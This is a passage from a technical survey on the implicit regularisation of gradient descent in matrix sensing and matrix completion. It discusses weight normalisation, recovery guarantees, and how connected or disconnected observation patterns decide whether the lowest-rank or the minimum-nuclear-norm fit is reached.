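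Weight normalisation, which trains the direction and size of a weight separately, is another remedy. *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes a PSD matrix as X = QΘQᵀ, where Q has r orthonormal columns and Θ is a symmetric r-by-r matrix. The loss is quadratic in Θ, so it no longer gets flatter along an unnecessary direction as that direction shrinks. If 𝒜 measures every entry, one step with the paper's step size sets Θ to exactly QᵀX⋆Q. The paper proves that, from a random Q, the method first passes through a slow phase of bounded length and then converges linearly to X⋆. Both phases are faster when Q has more columns.

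This theorem shows that weight normalisation converges fast, but not that it selects a low-rank fit among many, so it reveals little about implicit regularisation. The proof requires an extremely small RIP constant, and therefore a number of Gaussian measurements of order κ⁴n⁷r⁹r⋆²/(r − r⋆)¹². Since r is at most n, this is always more than κ⁴n⁴r⋆², whereas X⋆ has only n(n + 1)/2 unknowns. With that many measurements, no other matrix fits the data, and solving linear equations would give X⋆ directly.

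### Recovery in matrix completion

Since RIP fails in matrix completion, recovery proofs have to show that the iterates never concentrate in a few rows. Assuming this of X⋆ is not enough, because gradient descent could produce a large row even if X⋆ has none.

*Rank-1 Matrix Completion with Gradient Descent and Small Random Initialization* (2022), by Kim and Chung, proves that plain gradient descent from a small random start converges to the true matrix when that matrix is symmetric and has rank one. The proof uses a leave-one-out argument, which is related to the virtual sequences above. For each row l, it introduces an auxiliary run that does not depend on which entries of row and column l were observed. Because of this independence, and because the real run stays close to each auxiliary run, no entry of the real iterate can become much larger than the rest.

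Ma and Fattahi (2024) extended the guarantee to PSD matrices of higher rank and to factors with any number of extra columns, still without a penalty. Gradient descent from a start of size ε comes within order ε of X⋆, and the number of columns affects neither the speed nor the accuracy. The theorem requires about nr⋆⁹ observed entries, up to logarithms, while nuclear norm minimisation requires about nr⋆·log² n. For r⋆ = 5, r⋆⁹ is about two million, so the theorem requires fewer than all the entries only if the matrix has millions of rows.

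These theorems explain why a small start works for completion, but they do not test the 2017 conjecture, because in the problems they cover X⋆ is typically both the lowest-rank fit and the fit with the least nuclear norm. The two fits differ when there are fewer observations, and then the positions of the observed entries matter.

### Connected and disconnected patterns

Bai and colleagues, whose tests on 3-by-3 matrices came up earlier, describe the positions of the observed entries with a graph. Each row and each column is a vertex, and each observed entry is an edge joining its row to its column. They leave out rows and columns without observations. The pattern is connected if the graph is in one piece. A piece is complete if every entry where one of its rows meets one of its columns is observed. For film ratings, two users belong to the same piece if a chain of shared films links them.

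Whether a rank-one matrix can be recovered depends on whether the pattern of observed entries is connected. The matrix has entries of the form aᵢbⱼ. If the pattern has two pieces, doubling every aᵢ and halving every bⱼ in one piece leaves the observed entries unchanged but changes the unobserved entries that link the two pieces. If the pattern is connected and covers every row and column, and the observed entries are all nonzero, only one rank-one matrix fits them.

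In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two square factors on random 4-by-4 matrices of rank 1, 2 and 3. They observed as many entries as the matrix has degrees of freedom (7, 12 or 15), one fewer or one more, choosing the positions at random ten times for each number. They trained until the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁰. As with 3-by-3 matrices, gradient descent always found a lowest-rank solution on connected patterns, and always found a minimum nuclear norm solution on disconnected patterns whose pieces are all complete. On other disconnected patterns it generally found neither.

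No trained matrix has singular values of exactly zero, so they repeated the training from smaller and smaller starts and treated a singular value as zero if it kept shrinking.

Three 3-by-3 examples, each with one more observation than the last, show the differences. A question mark stands for an unobserved entry. The numbers for the first two examples are limits as the starting point shrinks to zero.

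| Observed rows | Pattern | Lowest rank | Rank reached | Least nuclear norm | Nuclear norm reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | two pieces, one incomplete | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12.07 |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | two complete pieces | 2 | 3 | 10.83 | 10.83 |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | connected | 2 | 2 | – | above the least |

The excess in the first row comes from the 2-by-2 piece with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?). If the missing entry is x ≤ 6, the piece has nuclear norm √((x − 1)² + 25), which has a minimum of 5 at x = 1. The piece has rank one only at x = 6, where the nuclear norm is 7.07. When Bai and colleagues trained on this piece alone, gradient descent from a small start filled in the missing entry as 6.

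This piece is a milder version of the counterexample Li, Luo and Lyu used to refute the conjecture. Stacking the two factors turns it into a 4-by-4 PSD problem with observed entries X₁₃ = 1, X₁₄ = 2 and X₂₃ = 3. Their counterexample has the same three observed positions, with values 1, 100 and 100. As edges of a graph, the three entries form a path, the smallest connected pattern that is not complete. Low rank and low nuclear norm therefore conflict as soon as a connected piece has an entry missing.

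Further tests used 10-by-10 matrices of rank one with 19 observed entries, the minimum for recovery. The observations filled the first row and column in one connected pattern and formed a Z shape in another. Gradient descent recovered 100 random matrices accurately from both, but its errors were much larger on a pattern of two separate blocks. Infinitely many rank-one matrices fit the observations in the two-block pattern, and gradient descent did not end at any of them. This matters more than the larger errors, which are not evidence about implicit regularisation because no method can recover a rank-one matrix from a disconnected pattern.

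Bai and colleagues' claim to have covered all 3-by-3 patterns also needs a small correction. They list 23 patterns up to reordering and transposing, but there are 25. The two missing patterns are connected and have five observations each.

### Why complete pieces give the least nuclear norm

On a disconnected pattern, each observed entry involves a row of U and a row of V from the same piece, so the flow splits into independent problems. Bai and colleagues' example is a 3-by-3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners, 5 in the centre, and nothing else observed. Gradient descent first fitted the corners, paused at a rank-one saddle, and then fitted the centre.

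As the start shrinks, the results approach matrices with rows

(1, s, 3), (s, 5, 3s) and (3, 3s, 9), with s between −√5 and √5.

All of them are PSD with trace 15, which is the smallest nuclear norm of any fit. The rank is one if s = ±√5 and two otherwise. The value of s depends on the angle between the directions in which the corners and the centre leave zero. A random start sets these two directions independently, so the probability of rank one is zero.

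Their proof for complete pieces in general has three steps, and assumes as the conjecture does that the limit exists and fits the data:

1. Rotate the rows and columns within each piece so that its observed block becomes diagonal, with entries μᵢ. Rotations change neither the flow nor the nuclear norm.
2. Every matrix with diagonal entries μᵢ has nuclear norm at least Σ|μᵢ|. To see this, take its inner product with the diagonal matrix of their signs, whose largest singular value is 1.
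3. From a vanishing start, each row of V aligns with the matching row of U, up to the sign of μᵢ. The product is then a PSD matrix times a diagonal matrix of signs. Its nuclear norm is the trace of the PSD matrix, which is Σ|μᵢ|.

These measurements do not have to commute, so the theorem confirms the conjectured preference in a case that the 2017 proof does not cover. The confirmation is weak, though, because the data fix the whole diagonal after the rotation, so all PSD fits have the same trace when the μᵢ are positive. The nuclear norm alone therefore does not determine which of them the flow will reach.

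### What the greedy description misses

On the corner-and-centre example, greedy low-rank learning reaches the same rank-one saddle as gradient descent, then fills the unobserved entries with zeros, which corresponds to s = 0. Gradient descent instead ended at a different s for each random start. The rank-one matrix that both methods reach first fits the corners and leaves the centre at zero, so it is a saddle even among rank-one matrices. This violates Li, Luo and Lyu's condition that each phase should end at a local minimiser for its rank.

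Bai and colleagues therefore replace that condition with a weaker one. The pairs of factors U and V whose rows span the same k-dimensional space form a set that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data. If the pattern is disconnected, this set contains smaller sets that the flow also cannot leave, in which the factors are zero outside one piece. The weaker condition only requires each stop to be a minimiser to second order within the set that the flow is following. They prove that if the largest singular value of the residual matrix is also unique, the flow leaves the stop along a path on which the rank is higher by one.

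Uniqueness can fail in very simple problems. If the data are X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 2, both diagonal entries grow at the same rate, so the rank jumps from zero to two without passing through one.

They also prove that for two square factors, every stationary point of the completion loss is a global minimum or a strict saddle. Li, Luo and Lyu's version does not cover this case, because the stacked factor has twice as many rows as columns. The new proof is short and has two cases. If both factors are invertible, a zero gradient implies a zero residual. If either is not, changing one row of U and one row of V can lower any remaining loss.

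The observation that connected patterns lead to the lowest rank has no comparable proof. The theorem on minimum rank assumes that the flow reaches the best fit at each rank before moving on to the next, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Experiments support the assumption. On 4-by-4 matrices of rank three with one entry hidden, the loss fell in steps, and each plateau lay close to the best approximation of the corresponding rank. Tests on 20-by-20 matrices of rank two gave the same result. But nobody has shown that connectivity makes the flow reach these best fits.

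### How small a start connectivity requires

A connected pattern of observed entries leads to the lowest rank only if the start is small enough, and how small depends on the observed values. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, ?), starting weights with a variance of about 10⁻⁷ were small enough to learn the rank-one value 6. Replacing the 3 with 20 changes the rank-one value to 40 and required a far smaller start. Bai and colleagues still saw the second singular value drop towards zero at a variance of 10⁻⁸³, or weights of about 3·10⁻⁴². With 100 in place of 20, they consider the rank-one value of 200 nearly impossible to reach in machine precision.

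The nuclear norm of the rank-one fit rises at the same time. For rows (1, a) and (b, ?) with positive a and b and ab > 1, the minimum nuclear norm is a + b, while the rank-one fit has nuclear norm √((1 + a²)(1 + b²)). The two values are 5 and 7.07 in the first example, and 22 and 44.8 in the second. As in the 4-by-4 counterexample, gradient descent from a practical start is least likely to reach the low-rank solution when that solution's nuclear norm is furthest above the minimum.

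Random sampling rarely produces disconnected patterns once there are enough entries for recovery. When Arora and colleagues observed 2,000 entries of a 100-by-100 matrix, for example, the chance of even one empty row or column was below one in ten million. They found low rank and higher nuclear norm, as Bai and colleagues' results would predict for a connected pattern. In the 2017 completion runs with only 25 observed entries of a 50-by-50 matrix, the entries would usually have fallen into several disconnected pieces, many of them complete because they consisted of a single entry or a few entries in one row. This may partly explain why gradient descent appeared to favour low nuclear norm in runs with very little data.
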